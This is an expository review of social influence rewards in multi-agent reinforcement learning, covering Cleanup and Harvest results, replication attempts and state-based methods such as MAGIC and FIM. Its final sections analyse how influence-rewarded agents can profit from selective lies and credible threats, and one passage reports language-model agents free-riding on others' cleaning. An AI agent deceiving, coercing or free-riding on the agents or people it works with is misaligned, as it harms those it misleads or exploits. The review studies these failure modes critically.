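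Jaques and colleagues also built a simpler test. One agent is trapped in a box, and another can either open the box or ignore it and eat from an endless supply of apples outside. After training with A3C alone, the free agent never opened the box. With the influence reward, it opened the box in 88% of trials, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward spiked when it did.

The test confirms that the reward works as designed, since opening the box greatly changes what the trapped agent does. It is weaker evidence that the reward encourages cooperation, because the one action with a dramatic effect also helped the trapped agent. As *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out, agents are rewarded for affecting others whether or not anyone benefits.

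### Influence through messages

In the second experiment, each agent sends a symbol at every step, and all the others receive it at the next step. The best settings had nine possible symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. Each agent has one policy for acting, which learns only from the extrinsic reward, and another for sending symbols, which also learns from the influence reward. This reward now measures how much a symbol changes the other agents' next actions.

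Jaques and colleagues expected the influence reward to produce useful messages. A listener can ignore any symbol, and it learns to act only from its own extrinsic reward, so it should respond only to symbols that help it. Groups with the influence reward learned faster and scored significantly higher for most of training than groups with the same message channel but no influence reward. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the message policy on the influence reward alone.

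Influence exceeded its average in less than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners responded to messages only occasionally. Agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and seeds. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages contained useful information. The correlation is consistent with that, but a group that trains well for some other reason might both respond more to messages and collect more apples.

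Two other metrics describe the agents' messages. Speaker consistency is high when an agent's symbols match its own actions, for example when it always sends the same symbol while cleaning. Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another agent's next action. Agents with the influence reward had more consistent symbols than the baseline. Their instantaneous coordination was also high, but only in steps where influence was at or above its average. This is partly a selection effect, because those are the steps in which a symbol most changed a listener's action probabilities.

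Speaker consistency is weak evidence of communication. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents on simple games with a message channel and found messages that predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. Instantaneous coordination measures how messages relate to the listener's actions, but it can miss real communication. Suppose a speaker always announces its move truthfully, and the listener's best reply depends on payoffs that change every round. The listener uses the message every time, yet over many rounds each symbol precedes each reply equally often, so the measure is zero. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message and checking whether the listener's action probabilities change, which is essentially the effect that the influence reward rewards.

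A later experiment casts more doubt on influence as a way to teach communication. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), two agents each see an image of a handwritten digit. One agent sends a symbol, the other tries to name the sum of the two digits, and both get a reward of 1 if the answer is right. Rewarding the speaker for influence led to useful communication in none of 50 runs, the same as with no extra reward. Rewarding it for sending different symbols in different situations worked in 98% of runs, and encouraging the listener to react to symbols worked in 88%.

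Eccles and colleagues explain the failure by considering a listener with a fixed policy. The speaker can maximize its influence on this listener while ignoring its own digit. The same problem arises with the leader and follower, since the leader's average influence is greatest when it chooses its actions by flipping a fair coin, which conveys no information about the world. In a second game, where one agent can see a treasure and only the other can reach it, rewarding influence again brought no significant improvement.

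These were fully cooperative two-player games, whereas Cleanup and Harvest are five-player social dilemmas. The failures therefore don't refute the earlier result, but they show that it doesn't carry over to every task in which communication would help. Angeliki Lazaridou co-wrote both papers, so the failures are less likely to come from a misunderstanding of the method.

### Influence estimated by the agents themselves

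In the third experiment, no central program has access to the agents' policies. Each agent learns a model of other agents, a neural network that predicts everyone's next action from their previous actions and from what the agent itself can see. To compute its own influence reward, the agent uses this model to predict what another agent would do next after its own action and after each alternative, then compares the predictions as before. Because the model predicts the next step, any agent can influence any other, and there is no longer a fixed set of influencers.

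The causal reading now needs a different justification, because an agent has access to everything that goes into its own choice but not to everything that goes into another agent's. Its action depends only on its own observation, its memory and a random draw from its policy. Given the observation and memory, only the random draw determines which action it takes, so a difference in what others do next is an effect of that action.

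This holds only if the model is accurate. The model learns from past play, so it has seen few examples of actions that the agent rarely takes in a given situation, and those actions can earn the most reward. Errors also don't cancel out, because KL divergence is never negative. If the model wrongly predicts that others will react, the agent gets a reward for influence it doesn't have.

To limit such errors, Jaques and colleagues rewarded influence only on agents within the influencer's field of view, where the predictions were more accurate. They acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together, but consider that reasonable because people also like company. Being near another agent can increase an agent's influence reward but never reduce it, so some of the change in behaviour may come from agents staying close together. This might help in some games but hurt in others,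 such as Harvest, where agents need to spread out.

For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained agents that learned the same model of other agents but got no influence reward. Learning to predict others helped these agents to some extent, perhaps because it taught them to notice what matters. Agents with the influence reward did consistently better. But the comparison agents had no incentive to stay close to others, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of influence from the effect of proximity.

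### The scores

The final scores below are the total reward of all five agents near the end of training. Inequity aversion, the best earlier method, reduces an agent's reward when it earns more or less than the others, so agents need to see everyone's rewards.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1073 |
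| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the social influence reward beat the A3C baseline in both games, and the basic version more than doubled its score in each. No single version beat inequity aversion, the earlier state of the art, in both games, although Jaques and colleagues write that their agents surpassed it. The basic and message versions beat it in Harvest and lost to it in Cleanup, while the version with a model of other agents did the opposite.

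The comparison with inequity aversion is also inexact, because the figures come from an earlier paper's separate training runs. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) notes that inequity aversion reached about 250 in Cleanup after 160 million steps, while social influence reached 200 after 300 million.

The two best basic scores came from different variants of the method. The Cleanup group had one influencer and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while the Harvest group had three influencers and used pointwise mutual information. In Cleanup, the influenced agents also received the influence reward, so they had a reason to respond to the influencer even when it gave them no useful information. The Cleanup score of 190 therefore reflects the effect of rewarding agents for being influenced as well as for influencing.

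The hyperparameter search for the influence method covered the number of influencers, the weight on influence and the divergence, none of which the plain baseline has. These extra options gave the method more chances to find a good result, and with only five seeds per setting, some of the best scores may be partly due to luck. Jaques and colleagues checked this by averaging over the five best settings of each method instead of using only the best one, and influence still did better.

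In some Harvest runs, one agent never learns to collect apples. This leaves fewer agents to exhaust the supply, so the group's total goes up. Jaques and colleagues excluded such runs, as in the earlier work on inequity aversion. Excluding them removes some misleadingly high scores, but the averages then don't reflect how often each method leaves an agent without apples.

As another check, they multiplied each group's total by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same. The influence agents still had the highest scores, but the penalty is mild. If four agents earn the same amount and the fifth earns nothing, G is only 0.2, so that group would still outscore an equal one if its total were more than 25% higher.

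Inequality was a bigger problem for agents that Jaques and colleagues trained directly on everyone's rewards. These groups achieved higher totals than selfish agents in both games, but in every Cleanup group that scored more than 20 in total, at least one agent earned nothing.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have tested the reward in the same games, but usually with a different learning algorithm and much less training. Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues (2019) released an open version of both games, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, including a command for training agents with a model of other agents. Their published results use a different algorithm, untuned PPO (proximal policy optimization), and they list A3C as untested.

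In the master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) also used PPO in both games and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards made a significant difference. PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all. Heemskerk did not tune the settings either, and says both conclusions apply only to untuned settings.

Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) tuned each method in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*. They gave each of the five agents a model of other agents and rewarded each one for influencing the agents it could see. In Cleanup, the influence reward performed only marginally better than plain PPO and about as well as a curiosity reward, which rewards an agent when its predictions about the environment are wrong. In Harvest, the influence reward and plain PPO did not differ substantially.

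The influence reward did about as well as curiosity, which isn't a social reward. If the influence reward works partly by getting agents to try unusual actions, another exploration bonus might do just as well. But Xiang and colleagues trained for at most one million steps, because they wanted to know which methods learn quickly. In the basic experiment of 2018, the weight on influence rose gradually over at least 20 million steps. The result from Xiang and colleagues therefore shows that influence doesn't help much early in training, but not whether it would help later.

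The most favourable evidence for the influence reward comes from a paper that proposes a competing method. In *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023) report that agents trained with their own reward earned 54% more than inequity-averse agents and 20% more than influence agents in Cleanup. In Harvest, the margins were 39% and 44%. These margins imply that influence agents earned about 28% more than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and about 3% less in Harvest.

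This order matches the original results for agents with a model of other agents, which did better than inequity aversion in Cleanup and worse in Harvest. This version therefore has some independent support, at least relative to inequity aversion. None of these studies repeats the original experiments with the same algorithm, settings and training length. The basic version's high Harvest scores, which were the most impressive original results, have the least independent support.

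### What later work compares against

The scores from 2018 are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have moved from A3C to other algorithms and often change the map or the number of agents, so a total such as 392 can't be compared directly across papers. For example, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) trains groups of two in both games. In Cleanup, its agents earned significantly more than either independent learners or inequity-averse agents.

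Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, try to get agents to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards, as Jaques and colleagues did. Jaques and colleagues reward agents for influencing one another, but here each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses that prediction to judge how well others are doing. The paper compares these agents with plain PPO and with several kinds of agents that can see everyone's true rewards, including inequity-averse ones. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that relied on the estimates produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much.

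Newer rewards still encourage influence but add elements that the original left out. *PIMAEX* (2025) combines an agent's influence on another agent's policy with that other agent's reward, so influencing another agent into a bad outcome lowers the influencer's own reward.

Cleanup is still used to study newer agents. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), groups of five copies of the same language model play a version of the game and write notes to themselves after each trial. One GPT-6 Sol agent noted that it had eaten 44 apples, up from 12 in the trial before, without cleaning anything. Another agent in the same group planned to let others do most of the cleaning while it harvested. In a GPT-6 Luna group, an agent that had cleared 49 cells of the river recorded that it had eaten no apples.

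## What changes when influence is measured on states and rewards instead of actions?

The social influence reward rewards an agent for changing what others do next, but an agent can also affect what happens to another agent without changing its actions. Suppose a door opens only while the leader stands on a switch. The follower can't see the switch, so it pushes on the door whether or not the leader is there. It walks through if the door is open and stays where it is otherwise. If the leader stands on the switch half the time, the leader has zero bits of influence on the follower's action and 1 bit on the follower's next position.

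An effect can also come too late for a one-step measure. If the leader unlocks a door that the follower reaches ten steps later, neither the follower's next action nor its next position changes, so a one-step measure gives zero. Later methods measure influence on states or rewards, and some measure it over more than one step. Nearly all of these methods were designed for teams that share a single reward.

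### Rewarding agents for opening doors

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts with an exploration problem. In its "pass" task, two agents start on the same side of a 30 × 30 maze and get a reward of 1,000 only when both have reached the other side. The door between the sides opens only while an agent stands on one of two switches, one on each side. One agent has to hold the door open while the other walks through to the second switch and lets its partner in. Agents that move at random almost never do this, so they rarely get a reward to learn from.

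A common remedy is curiosity, an intrinsic reward for visiting unfamiliar states. Here it is η/√N(s), where N(s) counts the visits to state s and η is a constant. But curiosity about its own position gives an agent little reason to go back to a switch it has already visited. Wang and colleagues therefore add a reward for influencing the other agent's state, which they call exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI). It is based on a conditional mutual information:

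I(S₂′; S₁,A₁ | S₂,A₂) = Σ p(s₁,s₂,a₁,a₂,s₂′) log [p(s₂′|s₁,s₂,a₁,a₂) / p(s₂′|s₂,a₂)]

Agent 1 is the influencer, agent 2 is the influenced agent, and s₂′ is agent 2's next state. Conditioning on agent 2's own state and action leaves only what agent 1's state and action add. At each step, agent 1 receives

r + u₁ + β log [p(s₂′|s₁,s₂,a₁,a₂) / p(s₂′|s₂,a₂)]

where r is the team's reward, u₁ is agent 1's curiosity reward and β is a weight.

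Suppose the leader is on the switch in only 1% of the steps in which the follower pushes at the door. When the follower gets through, the leader earns log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits. If the leader is there in half of those steps, it earns 1 bit, and if it is there in all of them, it earns nothing. As with the social influence reward, the reward is largest for rare events, which suits exploration.

Wang and colleagues found that the EITI reward was already highest around the switches and the door within 100 training updates. Agents with this reward learned to solve the task within 9,000 updates, while agents with the social influence reward did not, even with the same curiosity bonus. Agents with a simpler reward, based on each other's immediate curiosity, also solved the task, though much less efficiently, so sharing curiosity explains some of the benefit.

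### Opening the right door

EITI pays equally for opening a door to the goal and a door to an empty room. A second method, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), also takes into account how much the influenced agent gains. It is based on the value of interaction, the average over play of

r̃₂(s,a) − r̃₂(s₂,a₂) + γ [1 − p(s₂′|s₂,a₂) / p(s₂′|s,a)] V₂(s′)

Here s and a are the states and actions of both agents, and r̃₂ is agent 2's reward, including its curiosity reward. r̃₂(s₂,a₂) is the average of r̃₂ over agent 1's possible states and actions. V₂(s′) is agent 2's expected return from the next state s′, also including curiosity rewards.

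The factor in square brackets is zero when agent 1 makes no difference to agent 2's next state. If the leader is on the switch 1% of the time, the factor is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when the follower gets through the door. The leader's reward is then 9.9 before discounting if the room behind the door has a value of 10 to the follower, and zero if the room has no value. EITI would give the leader 6.64 bits in both cases.

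Wang and colleagues tested this difference in a maze with four rooms, only one of which contains the reward. Two of the six interacting switch-door pairs matter for reaching it. After 7,400 updates, EITI still gave about equal bonuses at all three doors, while EDTI gave clearly larger bonuses for the two useful pairs and its team performed better. But EDTI needs time to learn the value of each interaction. In the pass task, where every interaction is useful, it took up to 2,100 updates to pick out the switches and the door, and EITI learned faster.

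Adding the other agent's expected return directly to the influencer's reward worked badly in the pass task. That return also varies with the other agent's own exploration, regardless of what the influencer does. The factor in square brackets filters out much of this noise.

An agent can also influence another agent's health, not just its position. In another task, two agents can collect treasures worth 10 each or hunt a beast worth 300 that neither can defeat alone. Each agent loses health more slowly when both are within the beast's reach. EITI and EDTI therefore reward the agents for approaching the beast together, and agents trained with these rewards learned to catch it quickly. In a task where two agents had to push a heavy box together, agents trained with either reward did much better than the baseline agents, which struggled to earn anything.

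### The few moments when influence is possible

Most of the time, an agent can't affect a particular object or agent at all. Suppose the leader is next to the switch, the follower is pushing at the door, and the leader picks one of five moves at random. One move puts the leader on the switch and opens the door, so the leader's action carries H(0.2) = 0.722 bits about the follower's next position. If this situation arises once in a thousand steps and the leader has no influence the rest of the time, the average over all steps is 0.0007 bits, which makes the leader look almost irrelevant.

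Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore calculate influence separately for each situation:

C(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s)

Here j is the object of interest, s is the full current state, and A is an action drawn uniformly at random. Because A doesn't come from the leader's own policy, even a leader that always goes right can score highly. Seitzer and colleagues prove that if the next state depends on the action under one policy that gives every action some probability, it does so under all such policies, though the size of the influence can differ between them.

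The measure describes a situation rather than a particular action. A robot arm that is close enough to push an object but moves away still gets a high score, because another movement would have changed where the object ended up.

Seitzer and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated robot arm, with an object in place of a second agent. A neural network predicts the object's next position for 64 random actions, and the score is the average KL divergence of these predictions from their mixture. The score ranked a moment with influence above one without it 97% of the time, compared with 79% for a contact sensor and 84% for a score based only on the uncertainty of the object's next position. The labels for this test are approximate because they came from an estimate of how far the arm could move in one step.

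When Seitzer and colleagues rewarded the arm only for influence, it learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When they added influence as a bonus to a task reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times as fast as without the bonus.

Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to teams. In their method, SCIC, agent i's intrinsic reward is the sum, over every other agent j, of

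I(S′ⱼ; Aᵢ | Sᵢ = sᵢ)

A forward model predicts agent j's next state for randomly chosen actions of agent i. A second network then estimates the mutual information by learning to distinguish real pairs of actions and outcomes from mismatched ones.

SCIC fixes only agent i's own state, whereas the robot measure fixes the full state. SCIC can therefore average over situations where a teammate is near and situations where it is far away, unless agent i's state includes the teammate's position. SCIC also averages over what the other agents do, so it can miss joint effects, as in the alarm example.

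Du and colleagues tested SCIC in a simple two-dimensional simulation where agents chase prey, spread out over landmarks or form a line. Agents trained with SCIC generally earned more reward than agents trained with the social influence reward or with the same algorithm and no influence reward, although the advantage was small with four predators. With five predators, using recorded actions from past play instead of random ones made the results significantly worse. Du and colleagues attribute this to the recorded actions coming from a mixture of old policies, which makes them a poor basis for estimating causal effects.

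SCIC rewards an agent for being in a position to affect its teammates, regardless of what it then does. An agent can so receive as much reward for standing where it could block a teammate's path as for standing where it could help.

### Looking several steps ahead

MAGIC, from Yu and colleagues, addresses both delayed effects and unhelpful ones. It rewards the action an agent actually took, and it works in four stages:

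1. Start from a recorded situation and use a forward model to predict the next state after the agent's actual action. Do the same for 64 alternatives, keeping the other agents' actions the same.
2. Continue each prediction for two more steps, letting every agent respond according to its current policy.
3. At each step, measure the distance between each teammate's predicted state after the actual action and after each alternative. Average these distances over alternatives, teammates and steps.
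4. Multiply the result by a gate between 0 and 1, which is higher when the team's situation has just improved.

The gate depends on the team's advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the team's expected return from the task alone. The gate is 0.5 when the advantage is average, 0.73 at one standard deviation above average and 0.27 at one standard deviation below. It therefore reduces the reward for influence when the advantage is low, but doesn't remove it or turn it into a penalty.

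All agents also share one gate, so an agent that gets in a teammate's way just as a third agent scores still benefits from a high gate. Yu and colleagues tried giving each agent its own gate, based on the estimated value of its action, but the shared gate did slightly better in both tasks they tested.

They compared MAGIC with SCIC and the social influence reward in three tasks, using the same underlying algorithm. The table shows the final team returns, where higher is better.

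| Method | Predator and prey | Navigation | Mixed cooperation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence reward | 34.1 | −24.5 | −2.3 |
| Social influence reward | 42.9 | −23.9 | −1.3 |
| SCIC | 45.4 | −22.8 | −1.1 |
| MAGIC | 57.6 | −18.8 | −0.7 |

Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 26.9% over SCIC. The largest percentage gain, 36.4%, is in the mixed task, but it amounts to only 0.4 points because the returns there are close to zero. The gain in the predator task is more convincing, at 12.2 points with standard deviations of about 1.

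In these tasks, measuring influence on states instead of actions makes only a small difference. In the predator task, SCIC beats the social influence reward by 2.5 points. With a one-step horizon, MAGIC falls to 41.8, below both, and it scores 47.3 without the gate. Most of MAGIC's advantage therefore comes from combining a longer horizon with the gate.

Yu and colleagues also tested MAGIC on six scenarios from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and its successor, in which each agent controls one unit in the video game StarCraft II. MAGIC won 86.0% of battles on average, compared with 78.1% for SCIC and 73.3% for the same algorithm without an influence reward. The gain over SCIC ranged from 2.6 percentage points in an easy scenario to 14.1 in the hardest. In three of the scenarios, removing the gate reduced the average win rate from 88.8% to 84.4%, and looking only one step ahead reduced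 it to 82.5%.

### Getting everyone to push the same box

Agents that can influence the right things may still divide their effort among too many of them. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) illustrates this with two agents and two boxes. A box moves one cell when one agent pushes it and two cells when both push it together. The team gets 100 points if either box reaches a wall before time runs out, which requires the agents to keep pushing the same box together, and loses 1 point otherwise.

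Their method, the Focusing Influence Mechanism (FIM), treats the state as a list of numbers, or dimensions, such as the position of each box. For each dimension d, it compares the change that the agents' actions cause with the average change when one agent acts at random:

Infᵈ = Σᵢ ( |change in d| − average |change in d| when agent i acts at random )

Suppose that exactly one of an agent's eight possible moves pushes the box next to it. When both agents push the same box, it moves two cells. If one of them had moved at random instead, the box would have moved 1.125 cells on average, so each agent contributes 0.875 and the total is 1.75. If the agents push different boxes, each box moves one cell instead of the 0.125 cells a random move would average, and the total is again 1.75. This measure alone therefore gives the agents no reason to work together.

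FIM adds a memory of past influence, eᵈ, which grows with each new influence on dimension d and gradually fades. The intrinsic reward is

Σ over d of wᵈ · Infᵈ · max(eᵈ, 1)

where eᵈ is the memory from the previous step and wᵈ is a weight. After several steps of pushing the same box, that box's memory is twice as large as each box's memory would be if the agents had split up. Pushing together then earns twice as much as pushing separately.

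The weights are larger for dimensions whose changes vary little. The agents' own positions change all the time, while the boxes mostly stay still, so FIM directs the agents' influence towards the boxes. Park and colleagues found that only the full method solved the task. Removing either the memory or the weights made it fail. An earlier method that rewards agents for influencing hand-picked external features also failed, even though it targeted the boxes.

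FIM also had the highest success rates in StarCraft battles and simulated football where the team gets a reward only at the end. In a battle of three units against five, the weights were higher for the enemies' health, and the agents learned to attack one enemy at a time. In football, the weights were higher for the goalkeeper's position, and the attackers learned to draw the goalkeeper out of place and then score, so the reward led them to influence an opponent. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked with a grid of images as the state, FIM raised the return from 195.7 to 218.5.

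Park and colleagues tuned FIM's settings in their own experiments but ran many of the competing methods with their original settings, so some of FIM's margin may reflect tuning. FIM's weights also rest on the assumption that what rarely changes is worth changing. In the StarCraft battle, agents that avoided fighting kept their own health stable, so FIM gave more weight to changes in it. Park and colleagues see this as encouragement to fight, but the formula counts any change, so it rewards losing health as much as a method that considered value would reward preserving an advantage.

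### Crediting actions for what they can affect

FIM directs influence towards parts of the state, while Han, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use influence to decide who deserves credit. Their method, Influence Scope of Agents (ISA), begins with a short period in which one agent acts at random while the others' actions are held constant for an episode. For each action aᵢ and each dimension k of the state, it estimates

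I(Δsᵏ; aᵢ | a₋ᵢ)

where Δsᵏ is the change in that dimension and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. The action counts as a simple yes or no: either the agent took it or it didn't. If the mutual information is above a threshold of 0.3, dimension k belongs to the action's influence scope. An agent's scope combines the scopes of all its actions.

The agents then explore until they win once. While exploring, each agent gets a curiosity reward only for new values of the state dimensions it can influence. The final state of the winning episode becomes a goal, and the agents get a reward for bringing the state closer to it. For example, if the goal includes a dead enemy, only agents whose current action can affect enemy health get credit when that health falls. An agent that is walking at the time gets credit only for its own position.

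In StarCraft battles with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, ISA consistently outperformed the best earlier method and solved several tasks that the other methods failed. The largest reported margin is 56%, in a battle of two units against one. For that battle, Han and colleagues measured changes over two steps instead of one because the agents' actions take effect with a delay, so the result depends partly on a task-specific adjustment. In the ablation, ISA failed to learn without influence scopes, and its learning became unstable without the rule for assigning credit.

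ISA averages over situations, so an action that matters only in rare circumstances may fall below the threshold, which is the weakness Seitzer and colleagues wanted to avoid. The threshold may also need adjusting in games with more actions, although Han and colleagues used the same value in all their tasks. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the yes-or-no variable, which is only 0.21 bits for an agent that chooses evenly among 30 actions, so a threshold of 0.3 bits would exclude every action.

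### What each method requires

| Method | Measures influence on | Needs during training |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence reward | Others' next actions | Others' policies or a learned model of them |
| EITI | Another agent's next state | Both agents' states and actions, and estimates of how likely each next state is |
| EDTI | Another agent's next state and expected return | The same as EITI, plus the other agent's expected return |
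| SCIC | Others' next states | A forward model and a network that estimates mutual information |
| MAGIC | Others' states over several steps | A forward model, everyone's current policies and a central estimate of the team's return |
| FIM | Each dimension of the state | A forward model and a record of how each dimension changes |
| ISA | Each dimension of the state | A few thousand random steps and at least one success |

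The state-based methods use information about the whole team during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. They therefore suit a designer who trains all the agents together and are harder to use with agents that belong to different owners.

Measuring influence on the next state has an advantage while agents are still learning, because the probability of the next state, given both agents' states and actions, depends only on the rules of the environment and stays the same when a policy changes. MAGIC loses some of this advantage because it has to predict teammates' responses, which change throughout training.

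The causal interpretation also depends on what the state includes. Seitzer and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the full state and that someone has already divided it into meaningful parts. If agents choose actions partly based on a variable missing from the model's input, a shared cause can again look like influence, as in the lamp example. Choosing actions at random when collecting the data removes this problem, but random agents rarely reach interesting situations. Seitzer and colleagues got better models by training on all the data, despite the possible bias.

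### How model errors become false influence

Even simple counting can make an agent appear to have influence when it has none. Suppose the follower is on a slippery floor and moves forward half the time, whatever the leader does. After the first visit to a particular combination of positions and actions, the count assigns a probability of 1 to whatever the follower did. If EITI compares this with the correct overall probability of 0.5, the leader receives a reward of log(1/0.5) = 1 bit despite having had no influence. The error disappears with more visits, but two agents in a 30 × 30 maze can occupy about 810,000 combinations of positions.

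Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the counts with a neural network, which reduced memory use from 1.6 gigabytes to about 0.6 megabytes. The network can generalize across similar situations, but it made the estimates noisier and learning slightly slower.

A forward model can make a similar mistake by predicting different outcomes for actions that have the same effect. As with the learned models of other agents, these errors don't cancel out. Randomness can cause the same problem in MAGIC. If teammates choose their later moves at random, two simulated futures can diverge even when the first action made no difference. Yu and colleagues avoid this when they prove MAGIC's error bound by assuming either that nothing is random or that all the simulated futures share the same random events.

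Yu and colleagues measured how well the model separated actions with large effects from actions with small ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over three StarCraft maps, the score was 0.90 when MAGIC looked three steps ahead and 0.49 when it looked ten. The win rate fell from 88.8% to 68.2%, below the 75.6% the same algorithm achieved without an influence reward.

A forward model doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it ranks actions correctly. In one battle, adding noise that nearly quadrupled the prediction error reduced the win rate only from 95.6% to 91.5%. With twice as much noise, the separation score fell to 0.55 and the win rate to 82.4%, again worse than with no influence reward.

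The gate limits the damage from false influence. When Yu and colleagues added heavy random noise to movement in the predator task, MAGIC scored 14.2 without the gate and 22.8 with it. The algorithm without an influence reward scored 21.4, so even with the gate, measuring influence added only 1.4 points.

Training can correct some cases where the model overestimates an action's effect. Seitzer and colleagues let the robot explore by choosing the actions that the model predicted would have the largest effect, so the robot tries the overestimated action and the next update can use the result. Missed effects are harder to correct this way. They found that networks sometimes fail to learn that an action affects an object at all, and an agent that follows such a model has no particular reason to try that action.

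## When does rewarding influence help the agents being influenced?

An agent can earn an influence reward by helping another agent, blocking it or threatening it. Suppose an apple is worth 1 point to the follower. The leader can stand aside, or it can guard the apple and hit the follower if it comes near, which costs the follower 1 point. The follower sees what the leader does and goes for the apple with probability 0.9 if the leader stands aside and 0.1 if the leader guards it, so its expected reward is 0.9 in the first case and −0.1 in the second.

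These are the same probabilities as for the follower that copies the leader, so the social influence rewards are the same too. The two actions earn equal rewards if the leader does each half the time. If it stands aside nine times out of ten, the helpful action, standing aside, earns 0.036 bits, and the harmful one, guarding, earns 1.786, about 50 times as much. A leader trained on αe + βc therefore gains by guarding more often, unless guarding lowers its own extrinsic reward by more than 1.75β/α points.

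Suppose the apple is poisoned and takes 1 point from the follower if eaten, but the follower can't tell. Guarding the apple now protects the follower, but the influence reward is the same, because the formula includes the follower's action probabilities but not its reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways, and that the outcome may depend on the environment and the weight given to influence. But they argue that influence through messages doesn't have this problem.

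### The listener's freedom to ignore

One argument is that a self-interested listener will ignore any message that doesn't help it, so a speaker can gain influence only by sending useful information.

Suppose an apple appears at random on the left or right, and only the speaker can see it. The listener picks a side and gets 1 point if it finds the apple. If the messages are random, the listener gains nothing by following them, and once it stops responding, the speaker has no influence. If the speaker always lies, the listener can learn to go to the side the speaker didn't name, so even consistent lies are useful. Both cases fit the argument that a speaker keeps its influence only if its messages help the listener.

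But suppose the speaker tells the truth 60% of the time. The listener's best policy is still to follow every message, because it then finds the apple 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the speaker names each side equally often, it earns 1 bit per message, the same as a speaker that never lies. The argument therefore guarantees that a well-trained listener doesn't lose on average by listening, but not that the messages are as useful as they could be. A speaker that wants some of the apples for itself can lie about only those.

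The argument also depends on the agents meeting repeatedly. Jaques and colleagues point out that a speaker who keeps lying to the same listener loses influence over time, but may not in one-shot interactions. A listener that has learned to trust speakers will believe a new speaker's first lie. If the listener's policy is frozen after training, it will keep believing that speaker's lies however often they meet.

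Even while both agents are learning, the speaker may get no signal that lying will hurt it. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) note in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that standard reinforcement learning maximizes the return within one episode, so an agent gets no immediate feedback on how its actions change what others learn. Unless the listener has memory that lets it lose trust within the episode, a lie influences it as much as the truth does until training changes its policy.

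Some listeners can't find out that they were deceived. Suppose the listener can take a guaranteed 0.2 points or go to a place where there may be an apple worth 1 point. If the speaker falsely says the place is empty, a trusting listener takes the 0.2 points and never learns what it missed. It discovers the lie only if it sometimes explores the place despite what the speaker says.

How much a speaker can gain from lying depends on its other rewards. Jaques and colleagues cite a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that agents communicate less information as their interests diverge. The influence reward changes the speaker's interests. When a message policy learns from influence alone, as the best one in Cleanup does, its reward doesn't depend on who gets the apples. Adding extrinsic reward to the message policy can restore the incentive to lie.

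Threats are a more basic problem for the argument. When the leader guards the apple, the follower retreats because it would lose a point by going ahead. It retreats voluntarily and in its own interest, but it would have been better off if the leader had stood aside. Announcing that the leader will guard the apple has the same effect, provided the leader follows through. Being free to ignore messages protects a listener from empty talk, but not from credible threats. The correlation between being influenced and earning more doesn't show that influence helps, because it doesn't compare what influenced agents earned with what they would have earned had the influencer behaved differently.

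### Multiplying influence by the other agent's reward

One remedy is to make the influencer's reward depend on how the other agent fares. *PIMAEX* gives agent j the reward

Σₖ ( α·PIⱼₖ + β·PIⱼₖ·rₖ + γ·VIⱼₖ )

PIⱼₖ is agent j's influence on agent k's policy, rₖ is agent k's reward, and VIⱼₖ is the change agent j makes to agent k's expected return. α, β and γ are the weights on the terms. The α term is essentially the original influence reward, and the β term is new.

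*PIMAEX* measures influence on a policy by comparing agent k's response with its average response to the actions agent j did not choose. The leader in the apple example has only one alternative, so the influence is 2.54 bits whichever action it takes. Multiplying by the follower's expected reward gives 2.28 for standing aside and −0.25 for guarding, so the leader is no longer rewarded for the threat.

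However, suppose the follower gets 1 extra point in every round. The threat lowers its expected reward by as much as before, but that reward is now 0.9 under threat, and the leader gets 2.28 for guarding instead of a penalty. The β term reflects how well the follower is doing, not how much the leader has helped or harmed it. The γ term measures that help or harm directly, and is +1 for standing aside and −1 for guarding, with or without the extra point.

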